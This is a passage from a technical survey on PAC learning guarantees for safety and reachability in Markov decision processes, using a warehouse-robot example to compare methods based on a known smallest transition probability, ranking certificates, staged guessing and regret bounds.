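Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, develop this idea for systems with continuous states and random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. They assume that engineers know which disturbances can occur and how the system responds to each one, but not how likely each one is. The method first computes a safe region that the system cannot leave under any possible disturbance, so a system that reaches it stays safe forever. This step needs no samples because it does not depend on probabilities. The method then uses a finite number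 of sampled disturbances to certify starting states from which the system reaches the region safely, within a fixed number of steps, with probability at least 1 − ε.

Sampling therefore covers only the fixed number of steps before the system reaches the region, and over those steps a small error in a probability has a small effect. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the set of safe states contains no such region, the system has no chance of staying safe forever, wherever it starts. Their method can still fail to find a region that exists, in which case it issues no certificate.

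### Why detection in finite time is still possible

None of these results contradicts the theorem that the barrier algorithm finds every unsafe pair in finite expected time. The theorem's bound depends on the environment and can be arbitrarily large, while a PAC guarantee needs a single bound for all environments of the same size.

The two-bay warehouse shows how both can be true. Three state-action pairs matter: staying on the left, driving to the right and staying on the right. With free queries and p = 0.00005, the barrier algorithm takes 3/p = 60,000 queries on average to see a box fall. If the shelf is on the right, the algorithm needs about two more queries to flag the drive there. The learner has only about a 3% chance of seeing a box fall within 2,001 queries. For p = 0.00000005, the average is 60 million. The average is finite for every such warehouse, as the theorem requires, but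 it grows without limit as p shrinks, so no number N bounds it for all of them. The impossibility result of Akshay and colleagues for certificates has the same cause.

A bound can again hold for all environments if it can depend on how long an environment's long-run behaviour takes to show. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, measure this with the recurrence time, the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a set of states that it will never leave and has visited every state in that set twice. They take the slowest case among policies that always choose the same action in a given state. For a robot under the loose shelf, with p = 0.00005 and ε = 0.01, the recurrence time is about 92,000 minutes.

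Given this number, their algorithm learns a nearly best policy for any LTL formula from a number of samples polynomial in the recurrence time and the other inputs. It treats state-action pairs it has rarely tried as if they led to certain success, so it keeps returning to them until it has enough data. But in the two-bay warehouse the recurrence time grows in proportion to 1/p, so engineers who don't know how rarely boxes fall don't know it either.

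## What a known smallest probability makes possible

Engineers who do not know the recurrence time may still know p_min, the smallest positive transition probability. With p_min and free queries, a learner can certify every state-action pair as safe or unsafe, and the engineers can compute in advance how many trials this will take.

### Listing every possible outcome

The learner needs a complete record of what each pair can do, as it did for damage budgets. Count each combination of next state and damage signal as one outcome, and suppose again that p_min covers the probability of damage. With K pairs and at most m outcomes each, the record is complete with probability at least 1 − δ if K × m × (1 − p_min)^n ≤ δ. The learner therefore needs

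n ≥ ln(Km/δ) / (−ln(1 − p_min))

queries of each pair.

With 100 pairs, at most 10 outcomes each, p_min = 0.05 and a total error of 5%, the condition is 1,000 × 0.95^n ≤ 0.05. The smallest n that satisfies it is 194, so the learner needs 19,400 queries in all. If the engineers don't know that there are at most 10 outcomes, they can use p_min to bound the number. Probabilities add up to one, so no pair can have more than 1/0.05 = 20 outcomes, and 207 queries per pair are enough.

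The number of pairs has little effect on the queries needed per pair, since 1,000 pairs with 10 outcomes each would need only 238 queries per pair. Listing the outcomes also takes far fewer queries than estimating their probabilities. Estimating all 1,000 probabilities in the original example to within one percentage point would take about 53,000 queries per pair, by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality).

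### Finding the safe pairs in the graph

The record now forms a graph in which arrows lead from each state-action pair to its possible next states. The learner can find the safe pairs without taking any more samples:

1. Delete every pair that has caused damage.
2. Delete every pair that can lead to a state with no remaining pairs.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

If the record is complete, the remaining pairs are exactly the safe ones. A robot that uses only these pairs suffers no damage and always reaches a state where a safe pair is available.

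On the steep ramp, the axle snaps once in 1,000 fast turns, so p_min is 0.001. For four pairs with at most two outcomes each, the formula gives 5,073 queries per pair, about 20,300 in total. Step 1 deletes the fast turn in the bend. Step 2 deletes rolling down the slope and, when repeated, the decision to descend, which leaves only parking at the top. The barrier algorithm finds the same three unsafe pairs after 4,005 queries on average, but without p_min it cannot rule out others.

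The search never uses the size of a probability. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, note that these sizes are also unnecessary for a much larger class of requirements, including everything that linear temporal logic can express. The states from which a policy can meet such a requirement with probability one depend only on the graph, and fast graph algorithms can find them. However, the graph must record which action each arrow belongs to, which their definition leaves out. If a robot at the edge of a loading dock can end up either in a parking bay or on the ground, it matters whether two different actions lead to these outcomes or one action can lead to both.

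The learner can now certify both unsafe and safe pairs. As before, a deleted pair is certainly unsafe if the damage signal is accurate. The record is now complete with at least 95% probability, so the learner can stop and declare the remaining pairs safe.

The engineers also know in advance the maximum number of times the learner will try each unsafe pair. In the example with 100 pairs, that maximum is 194.

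All this requires free queries or some other way to return to every pair repeatedly. Without free queries, the learner has to travel to each pair, and knowing p_min does not help much with that. In a warehouse with 10 states, the learner might need nine lucky steps in a row to reach the last one, and with p_min = 0.05 the probability of that could be as low as 0.05^9, or about two in a trillion. In a single run without resets, the learner gets only one try at a pair that leads to a permanent dead end.

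### Bounding the probability of reaching a target

Engineers may want to know how likely an event is, not just whether it is possible. Statistical model checking estimates this probability by simulating a system many times and calculating a confidence interval. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) uses it to find the highest probability with which any policy can reach a target. The learner is given p_min and restarts each run from the same initial state.

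The method also covers games in which an opponent tries to keep the probability of reaching the target low. If the opponent makes every choice and the target is damage, the method gives the lowest achievable probability of damage, the quantity that defines an unsafe pair.

The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for each state. Suppose it has tried an action n times and allows an error probability of δ_T for each transition. It subtracts

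c = √(ln(1/δ_T) / (2n))

from the observed frequency of each next state, which gives a cautious estimate of that transition's probability. These estimates add up to less than one. For the lower bound, the algorithm assumes that the missing probability never leads to the target, and for the upper bound it assumes that it always does.

In one of their examples, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. Suppose only one of the first five attempts reaches the target. With δ_T = 10%, c is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the probability of reaching the target is between 0 and 0.68. After 500 attempts, the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

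The upper bounds need extra care because ordinary updates may never lower them in an end component. An end component is a set of states and actions in which a run can stay forever while moving between any two of the states. Every upper bound starts at 1, and in an end component each state's bound can stay at 1 because its neighbour's is also 1. The safety equation had the same circularity for a parked robot, which is the simplest end component.

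The algorithm solves this by lowering each upper bound in an end component to that of the component's best exit, or to 0 if the component has no exit and does not contain the target. It must first check that it hasn't missed an exit. An exit has probability at least p_min, so the algorithm requires at least ln(δ_T)/ln(1 − p_min) samples of each action that seems to stay inside. For p_min = 1/3 and δ_T = 10%, six samples are enough.

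*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) revises the 2014 method that Ashok and colleagues improved on. The 2014 method already used upper and lower bounds and treated end components separately, but it was meant mainly to prove that such guarantees are possible. Ashok and colleagues calculated that it would need about 10^338 steps on a benchmark with 272 states before it could update a single bound.

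### When the algorithm stops, and how long it takes

The algorithm by Ashok and colleagues alternates between simulating a batch of runs and recalculating the bounds. It stops when the two bounds for the initial state are less than ε apart. The i-th calculation may fail with probability at most δ/2^i, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. Stopping the algorithm early still gives an interval that is correct with probability 1 − δ, although it may be as wide as 0 to 1. They prove that with suitable batch sizes the algorithm almost surely reaches any chosen precision, but the batches in the proof are far too large to use.

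The experiments covered 16 benchmarks, each run for up to 30 minutes. One version of the algorithm was given only p_min, while the other was also given the number of possible next states for each state-action pair. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | States | Interval width with p_min only | Interval width with successor counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ij-3 | 7 | 0.002 | 0 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.009 |
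| zeroconf | 670 | 0.059 | 0.00007 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.867 | 0 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0.026 | 0 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.006 |

With p_min alone, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on six of the 16 benchmarks and still ran from 0 to 1 on five. With the successor counts, it was narrower than 0.1 on all 16, and the algorithm found the exact value on eight. Both versions visited every state of wlan-0, but the version with only p_min still gave a wider interval there because it had to allow for next states that did not exist.

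These intervals are less useful for deciding whether a probability is exactly zero. Suppose an action has led to a safe parking bay in all 500 trials. With δ_T = 10%, the upper bound on the probability of damage is still about 0.05, because the algorithm counts the missing probability as damage. If p_min is 0.05, the chance that 500 trials would miss another possible outcome is less than one in 100 billion, so the graph search would already treat the action as safe.

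Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, extend the method to long-run average rewards. Alur and colleagues had shown that no PAC algorithm exists for these rewards without further knowledge, but knowing p_min makes one possible. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the error in the average from the confidence intervals they obtain, which avoids using samples on transitions that hardly affect the result. They reject the more obvious approach of estimating every probability to a fixed precision and applying a general theorem about how much such errors can change the average, because it needs an enormous number of samples even for a handful of states.

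### Other things engineers might know

The successor counts in these experiments could come from a design document that lists everything an action can do. If the counts also cover damage, a learner can check off outcomes as they occur and stop when it has seen them all. It doesn't need p_min and makes no statistical error, though nobody can say in advance how long it will take. But the count alone may reveal that an action is dangerous. The fast turn always ends with the lift taking the robot back to the top, so engineers who know that it has two outcomes already know that something can go wrong.

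The recurrence time of Perez and colleagues measures how long a run takes to show its long-run behaviour. Engineers might estimate it from the logs of a similar warehouse, but only if the logs are long enough to contain the rare events. They can also calculate an upper limit from p_min:

recurrence time ≤ 2S × ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^S),

where S is the number of states. The limit can be extremely loose. In one of their experiments, a robot on a small grid had to visit two places again and again without falling into a trap. With 12 states, a smallest probability of 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 22 billion steps, while the true recurrence time was 19.

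Even with the true value, the learner must try each pair about 71 million times, by Perez and colleagues' theorem, to find a policy within 0.3 of the best with 90% probability. The run took about 40 minutes, and every policy it produced was optimal, which suggests that far fewer samples would have been enough.

Svoboda and colleagues object to both p_min and the recurrence time because these are facts about an environment that is supposed to be unknown. They instead use the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps a policy takes to reach its target, counting runs that never arrive as zero. The engineers choose a limit ℓ on this distance, and the learner looks for a policy nearly as good as the best one within the limit. If the best policy overall has a distance greater than ℓ, the guarantee still holds, but the learner may miss that policy.

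This makes ℓ more like a deadline than a measurement. The number of samples grows as S⁶Aℓ³/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. For 10 states, two actions, ℓ = 50 and ε = 0.1, this gives 2.5 × 10^17 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of samples must depend on ℓ to some extent, because the decision that matters may come only after about ℓ steps, and the learner cannot find out which action is right until it reaches that point.

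*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this approach to two players who do not share what they observe. It defines the distance slightly differently, averaging only over runs that arrive. If this average is at most L, at most a fraction ε of the arriving runs take longer than L/ε steps, so a learner can ignore everything after that. The paper also shows that the distance is at most (1/p_min)^S, which is about 10^13 steps for 10 states and p_min = 0.05.

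Setting a deadline is reasonable for a delivery, but it does not help to certify that a parking bay is safe forever, because damage after the deadline still counts. Svoboda and colleagues leave safety requirements to future work.

### Certifying that a policy reaches its target

To prove that a given policy reaches its target with probability one, Akshay and colleagues use a ranking certificate (formally, a ranking supermartingale). It gives each state a number V(s) ≥ 0 such that

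V(s) ≥ E[V(s′)] + g

for every state s outside the target, where s′ is the next state and g is a fixed positive number. The rank falls by at least g per step on average and can't go below zero, so the robot can't avoid the target forever.

Suppose the robot presses a button until a gate opens, which happens with probability 0.1 per press, and then drives through the gate to the dock. The ranks 11 at the button, 1 at the open gate and 0 at the dock form a certificate with g = 1. At the button, the average next rank is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10, which is 1 less than the current rank. These ranks are the expected numbers of steps to the dock. In a finite MDP, a certificate exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability one from every state, including states the robot would never visit from its usual starting point.

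Their proof that, without p_min, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to learn a certificate needs a small repair. It uses a three-state example like the one with the gate and wrongly assumes that the learner cannot produce a correct certificate before it has seen the gate open. Ranking the three states 2, 1 and 0, from farthest to nearest the target, is correct however rarely the gate opens, so a learner could output these ranks without taking any samples.

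An example with two rooms, A and B, avoids this problem. In one warehouse, A leads to B and B leads to the dock. In another, the two rooms are swapped. Each door opens with probability p per step, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. A correct certificate must rank the rooms in opposite orders in the two warehouses, but the learner can only guess which warehouse it is in until a door opens. The number of samples needed therefore grows without limit as p shrinks, as it did with the two buttons.

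Akshay and colleagues also prove that a proposed certificate cannot be checked under the same conditions. The three-state example does show this, because the ranks 2, 1 and 0 are correct if the gate opens once in a billion steps and wrong if it never opens.

### The cost of a ranking certificate

If p_min is known and the policy reaches the target from every state, a learner can find a certificate. In Akshay and colleagues' method, the learner estimates the transition probabilities and ranks each state by the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model. In that model, the rank falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If B is the largest rank and η is the total error in the estimated probabilities, the rank falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average in the true process, so the certificate is correct whenever η is below 1/B.

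The analysis requires a limit on B to fix the precision in advance. Let D be the length of the shortest route to the target from the furthest state. From any state, the robot reaches the target within D steps with probability at least p_min^D, so the expected number of steps is at most D/p_min^D. After allowing for errors in the model, the analysis requires η to be below (p_min/2)^D/(2D). The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with D. For D = 9 and p_min = 0.05, the total error must be below about 2 × 10^−16, and estimating even one probability that precisely takes roughly 10^31 samples. The learner does not know D either, so it has to use the largest possible value, S − 1.

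The condition η < 1/B was tested on seven small MDPs to see how conservative it is. For each MDP, a certificate was calculated for one set of probabilities, then checked to see whether it was still correct after the probabilities were changed slightly.

| Benchmark | Largest rank B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward moves rare (0.01) | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
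| Cycle, one rare forward move | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cycle, forward moves at 0.1 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Graph without cycles | 3.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Grid | 5.0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Chain | 15.7 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 100 states, one rare move | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

The condition failed on three benchmarks, but the certificate remained correct on all seven. The condition is too strict because it multiplies the largest rank anywhere by the total error everywhere, so one state that is slow to leave can make it fail. Akshay and colleagues chose both sets of probabilities themselves, so the experiment did not involve learning from samples.

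They leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary. With free queries, which their model-learning step also needs, it is not. The learner can skip the estimates and build the ranks from the graph. If the shortest recorded route from s to the target has d steps, let

V(s) = p_min + p_min² + … + p_min^d.

From s, the robot moves one step closer with probability at least p_min, which lowers the rank by p_min^d. At worst, it otherwise lands in one of the states furthest from the target, where the rank is higher by p_min^(d+1) + … + p_min^D. The average fall is therefore at least

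p_min × p_min^d − (1 − p_min) × (p_min^(d+1) + … + p_min^D) = p_min^(D+1),

which is positive. For the gate, with p_min = 0.1, the ranks are 0.11, 0.1 and 0, and the rank at the button falls by 0.001 on average. The learner only needs to have seen, from each state, one move that brings the robot closer to the target. For 10 states, p_min = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, 104 queries per state are enough. The fall per step is tiny when D is large, but the definition only requires it to be positive.

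### Reaching a target is not the same as avoiding damage

A certificate that the robot reaches the dock does not rule out damage on the way. A robot that takes every corner fast still reaches the dock with probability one if a technician repairs every broken axle. Safety does not guarantee arrival either, because a robot that stays parked is safe but never reaches the dock.

The two properties also need different evidence. To prove that a policy reaches its target with probability one from every state of a known, finite set, the learner only has to observe a route from each state to the target, even if p_min is unknown. Knowing p_min adds a limit on how long this takes, and numbers for the ranks. To prove that a policy avoids damage, the learner must show that no route to damage exists, which it cannot do from observations alone.

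Ranking certificates cannot prove a policy safe if damage is modelled as a dead end. In such a model, a policy that reaches the dock with probability one would never suffer damage on the way, so proving that it reaches the dock would also prove it safe. But a ranking certificate requires the target to be reachable from every state, and the dock cannot be reached from the dead end, so no policy would have a certificate. Akshay and colleagues leave requirements that combine reaching a target with avoiding danger to future work.

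### Does anyone know p_min?

All these methods face the objection that p_min is itself a fact about the unknown environment. Palasamudram and colleagues treat it as unknown in reinforcement learning and replace it with a series of guesses. Svoboda and colleagues point out that a guarantee based on such a number holds only if the number is right.

Ashok and colleagues reply that p_min is a relatively light assumption in many realistic cases. Chemists usually know limits on the rates of the reactions they model, and software can read p_min from a program written in the language of PRISM, a widely used model checker, without building the set of states. Both examples are convincing, but in both, people have designed the randomness or measured it well. For instance, a communication protocol that waits for a random time has a smallest probability because a programmer chose one. The examples don't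 show that p_min would be known for an event such as an axle snapping, whose probability nobody chose.

No amount of data can show that p_min is low enough, just as no amount could confirm the manufacturer's guarantee for the slot machines. The learner can conclude only that p_min was too high, if an outcome turns up far less often than p_min allows.

Engineers can protect themselves by choosing a much smaller p_min, but they then need many more queries. With p_min = 0.000001, each of the 100 pairs in the earlier example needs about 9.9 million. A fast simulator may be able to run that many, but then p_min describes the simulator, and the certificate applies to the warehouse only if the simulator includes everything that can go wrong there.

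They can also treat the number as a tolerance, q, and stop claiming that rarer outcomes are impossible. Suppose again that each of 100 pairs has at most 10 outcomes. After about 14.5/q queries of each pair, there is at least a 95% probability that every pair's chance of producing an unrecorded outcome is below q. The constant is larger than before because several rare outcomes may be missing at once. If every pair's chance is below q, a robot that uses only the pairs left by the graph search has at most an H × q chance of damage in H steps. For a 1% risk over a shift of 1,000 steps, q is 0.00001 and each pair needs about 1.45 million queries. Like the earlier guarantees for a fixed number of steps, this one holds whatever the smallest probability in the warehouse is, but it does not certify that any pair is safe forever.

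## Being right after a finite but unknown time

A learner that does not know p_min can guess it and keep lowering the guess. Palasamudram and colleagues use this approach to reach a target with the highest possible probability. They prove that, with probability one, the learner eventually outputs only optimal policies, but neither the learner nor its engineers can tell when this has happened.

### Guessing in stages

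The algorithm runs in stages k = 1, 2, 3, .... In stage k, it sets three numbers to 1/2^k: the guess for p_min, the permitted probability of failure, and the tolerance, which is how far the output may fall short of the best policy. It then simulates N_k runs from the initial state. At each step, the learner takes a random action with fixed probability μ, and otherwise takes an action that looked best in the previous stage.

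The learner adds the results to the counts from earlier stages and merges each end component (a region where a run can circulate forever) into a single state. It then bounds the probability of reaching the target, much as Ashok and colleagues do, and outputs a policy that is best according to the upper bounds.

The learner uses the guess to decide whether a loop has an exit. In stage 2, it assumes that any exit has a probability of at least 1/4, so it needs only 17 tries to be 99% sure that an action has no exit. If the true exit probability is 0.01, the learner will miss the exit in 17 tries 84% of the time.

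The guess halves at each stage, reaching 1/64 in stage 6 and 1/128 in stage 7. If p_min is 0.01, the guess is too high for the first six stages and low enough from stage 7 onwards. Even if p_min is one in a billion, the guess is low enough from stage 30.

### Why only finitely many stages fail

Once the guess is low enough, each stage produces a policy within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. Palasamudram and colleagues get from nearly optimal to optimal by having the learner output only policies that take one fixed action in each state. With 10 states and two actions, there are 1,024 of these. Because the number of such policies is finite, there is a gap between the best success probability and the next one down. If the best policies succeed 90% of the time and the next best 87%, the gap is 0.03. The tolerance falls below this in stage 6, and from then on any policy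 within the tolerance must be one of the best.

With p_min = 0.01 and a gap of 0.03, both conditions hold from stage 7. Each later stage can still fail, but with a probability that halves every time. The Borel–Cantelli lemma covers this situation. If the probabilities of a series of events add up to a finite number, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. The reason is that the sum equals the expected number of events, and a number with a finite average cannot be infinite with positive probability. Here the sum from stage 7 onwards is at most

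1/128 + 1/256 + 1/512 + … = 1/64,

and the first six stages can add at most six failures.

This argument depends on the error probability shrinking. If every stage had an independent 5% chance of failing, the probabilities would sum to infinity and the learner would never stop outputting bad policies, with about one in every 20 stages failing.

The theorem therefore implies that, with probability one, there is a finite stage after which every output is optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues call the first stage that meets both conditions K_opt, and in places they write as if only optimal policies could follow it, which is slightly more than they prove. In the example K_opt is 7, but stage 7 may fail with probability up to 1/128, and stage 8 with probability up to 1/256. The last failure comes at a random stage, which can be later than K_opt. The proof limits the chance of any failure from stage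 7 onwards to 1/64, and from stage 20 onwards to about two in a million.

The theorem also leaves a small gap, because it establishes only that a suitable number of runs N_k exists, while the algorithm has to calculate it. The proof uses a number of steps large enough to settle almost every run, and that number depends on the environment. A learner that knows the number of states S can calculate a safe value, because once the loops are merged and the guess is low enough, a run ends within S steps with probability at least (1/2^k)^S.

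### How late the last mistake can be

Palasamudram and colleagues also calculate how small the gap can be. They assume that all probabilities are fractions and that every policy eventually finishes. Let D be the largest common denominator that any state-action pair needs for its probabilities. For S states and A actions, two different success probabilities then differ by at least

(2D)^(−2AS) × 2^(−2S).

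For 10 states, two actions and D = 20, this is about 10^−70, and the tolerance falls below it in stage 233. Most gaps will be far larger than this worst case.

The paper describes D as roughly 1/p_min and notes that it can be higher, but the difference can be large. Suppose one road takes the robot to the dock with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.5001. The smallest probability is 0.4999, which the guess covers from stage 2, but the gap between the roads is 0.0001, which the tolerance doesn't reach until stage 14. Knowing p_min is therefore not enough to determine K_opt.

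The limiting result does not require the guesses. A simpler learner can try every reachable action again and again, treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and output the best policy for that model. With probability one, it has seen every possible transition after a finite time. From then on, small errors in the frequencies cause only small errors in each policy's estimated success probability. Once the errors in these estimates are below half the gap, the output is optimal. With the guesses, each stage also has a known failure probability once the guess is low enough.

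### The order of the quantifiers

Two promises use almost the same words:

- For each environment there is an N such that, with 95% probability, the learner is right from trial N onwards.
- There is an N such that, for all environments of a given size, the learner is right from trial N onwards with 95% probability.

The impossibility proofs of Alur, Yang and their colleagues rule out a single limit on the number of trials needed that holds for every Markov decision process. They do not rule out a learner that is right after finitely many trials in each process, where that number varies between processes and is not known in advance.

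When p_min is unknown, the barrier learner of Castellano and colleagues has a guarantee of the first form, that it will be right after a finite but unknown number of queries. On the steep ramp, completing the table with 95% probability takes about 12,000 queries if the axle snaps once in 1,000 fast turns, and about 12 million if it snaps once in a million. Knowing p_min gives a guarantee of the second form, with a limit on queries known in advance, because it rules out the ramps that would need more.

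The staged learner's guarantee also has the first form, and the learner cannot tell when it has become right, as this example shows. A road takes the robot to the dock 90% of the time and otherwise ends in a ditch. A button next to the road has never done anything. The road is the best choice if the button is dead, but if each press has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening a gate to the dock, the best policy is to keep pressing, which succeeds with probability one.

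Until the gate opens, the data look the same in both warehouses, and once the learner has classified the button as a closed loop, it recommends the road at every stage. This output is already final in one warehouse but wrong in the other. Waiting for the output to stay unchanged for 20 or 100 stages would not help, because the gate could open even more rarely.

The same thing happens with safety. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that any requirement in linear temporal logic reduces to reaching the set of states from which some policy meets the requirement with probability one. For "always stay safe", this set is the region where the robot can avoid damage forever. The learner's estimate of this region includes a parking bay under a loose shelf until a box falls.

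### Results on nine benchmarks

Palasamudram and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine standard models, with 10 trials each. The table lists the best possible probability of reaching the target, the learned policy's probability of reaching it, and the stage and number of samples at which the learned policy's success rate settled.

| Benchmark | States | States seen | Best | Learned | Stages | Samples |
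|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Firewire | 623 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Philosophers 3 | 956 | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
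| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |

Eight of the nine benchmarks settled by stage 2, when the guess, the tolerance and the permitted failure probability were all still 1/4. The theorem guarantees very little at that stage, so the early success has more to do with the benchmarks than with the theorem. On six of them the best probability is 1, so once a policy always succeeds, no rare event can reveal a better one. On Zeroconf the best probability is 0 to two decimal places, so any policy would have passed. None of these seven resembles the warehouse with the button, where a rare event changes which policy is best. On Pacman and CSMA, the learned policy's measured success rate was 0.01 below the best. This may be sampling noise, but the figures do not confirm exact optimality.

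The bounds took much longer to settle than the policies. On Philosophers 3, the policy was right from stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The researchers could see that the policy was right because they knew the correct answer.

The program they tested also differed somewhat from the algorithm in the theorem. With 10 states and two actions, the proof's formulas require about 10^75 runs in stage 7, even if the learner always acts at random and 10 steps are enough to settle a run. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number astronomically large and instead let N_k grow with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states discovered. They also stop a run that has found no new state for S² steps, and stop the whole algorithm when another stage narrows the bounds by less than a chosen amount. This last rule is practical, but it would also stop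 the algorithm in the warehouse where the gate has yet to open.

### An earlier result based on average rewards

Two years earlier, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that a learner can find optimal policies for temporal logic in the limit. They translate each requirement into long-run average rewards using a reward machine, a finite-memory device that bases rewards on what has happened so far. The learner then solves a series of discounted problems, where stage k has discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and permitted failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so the Borel–Cantelli argument applies again.

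This learner raises the discount factor from stage to stage. It never guesses p_min, because PAC algorithms for discounted rewards don't need it. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot parked under a shelf that drops a box once in a million minutes, to avoid a 1% risk of crashing on the way to a safe bay. The safe bay becomes the better choice at about stage 10,100, when the discount factor passes 0.9999. If the box falls once in a billion minutes, the change comes after about 10 million stages.

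Palasamudram and colleagues describe the earlier result as convergence in value only, meaning that the policies' scores approach the best score without necessarily reaching it. However, the theorem that Le and colleagues prove is stronger than that. With probability one there is a stage after which every output is optimal for the average reward, and their translation ensures that it is then optimal for the original requirement too. The proof uses the same kind of gap between policies. (Its last line prints 4/3 of the gap where the calculation gives 3/4, and the argument needs a number below 1.)

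The real differences are that Le and colleagues report no experiments and use a reward machine that has to record which transitions have occurred, whereas Palasamudram and colleagues work with the environment's own probabilities. With the reward machine, 20 possible transitions already give about a million combinations. Working with the environment's probabilities makes it easier to see what delays the learner.

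Guessing an unknown number is an older idea. According to Le and colleagues, Brafman and Tennenholtz suggested it in 2003 for the mixing time, which is how long a policy takes to approach its long-run average. The mixing time depends on the tolerance, so reducing the tolerance changes the number to be guessed. Guessing p_min avoids this problem because p_min does not depend on the tolerance.

### Low regret with endless mistakes

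Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, object that asymptotic guarantees say nothing about performance during learning. They measure regret, the total shortfall over K episodes:

R(K) = sum over k from 1 to K of (best success probability − success probability of policy k).

An algorithm is regret-free if R(K)/K, its average regret over K episodes, approaches zero as K grows. In each episode, the paper's algorithm chooses the policy that would be best if every uncertain probability took its most favourable plausible value. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of K, so it is regret-free.

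A learner whose average regret tends to zero can still output infinitely many bad policies. Suppose it outputs a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one in all the others. After a million episodes it has output 1,000 useless policies, so its average regret is at most 0.001, and this average keeps falling towards zero as the episodes continue. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that, even for two slot machines, no algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound for a small enough tolerance with expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. To keep expected regret low whatever the payout rates are, the learner has to keep returning to the machine that looks worse.

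An ordinary PAC guarantee allows a learner to stay half the tolerance short of the best policy forever. Dann and colleagues therefore propose Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of mistakes at every tolerance at once and makes the policies converge with high probability. Their algorithm achieves this for episodes of fixed length, where the impossibility proofs for requirements with no time limit do not apply.

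Engineers who know p_min can calculate the regret bound, which is an advantage over the staged learner's guarantee. They can stop once the bound on R(K)/K is small enough and pick one of the K policies at random. The expected shortfall of that policy is the average regret, whereas the last policy might be one of the bad ones. But for 10 states, two actions and p_min = 0.05, the formula of Majumdar and colleagues gives about 5 × 10^25 episodes before the average regret is below 0.1 with 90% confidence.

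### What a deployer can do with the promise

If the robot can always be repaired, its owners can run the latest policy and let learning continue in a simulator. With probability one, only finitely many of the policies they install will be worse than the best policy. They cannot say how many there will be or how much loss they will cause.

Learning in the warehouse itself is less attractive because the probability μ of a random action never shrinks, so the robot keeps trying unsafe actions even after its outputs have become optimal. With two actions at the top of the ramp and μ = 0.1, it will keep descending on at least 5% of its visits there. But the barrier learner stops taking an action once it has flagged it.

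A fixed budget of stages does give a usable statement, but a conditional one. After 10 full stages with the theoretical sample sizes, the engineers can say:

> If no possible transition has a probability below 1/1,024, this policy is within 0.001 of the best with at least 99.9% probability.

This is an ordinary PAC guarantee with an assumed p_min. Engineers willing to assume it at the start could have gone straight to stage 10. The stages are useful when nobody wants to commit to a value, since each one weakens the assumption by half. If the engineers are 99% sure that the assumption holds, the total risk of a worse policy is about 1.1%.

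More generally, a probability distribution over possible warehouses is enough to choose a budget. The last failing stage is finite with probability one in each warehouse, so some number of stages is enough in 99% of cases, averaged over that distribution. The guarantee is only as reliable as the distribution, and data without a rare event provide little basis for deciding how much weight to give that event.

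The same approach can produce a list of safe actions if the learner has free queries. In the earlier example of 100 state-action pairs with at most 10 outcomes each, stage 10 takes about 14,200 queries per pair. The safe verdicts are then all correct with 99.9% probability if no outcome has a probability below 1/1,024. Each later stage halves the guessed minimum probability and slightly more than doubles the number of queries.

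## Exploring only what has already been certified safe

Most of the learners described so far discover unsafe actions by suffering damage. That is acceptable in a simulator, or when a technician can replace a snapped axle, but not when a single accident would destroy the robot. To avoid damage from the start, a learner must certify each action as safe before taking it. It builds a list of safe actions but may never find out which of the others are unsafe.

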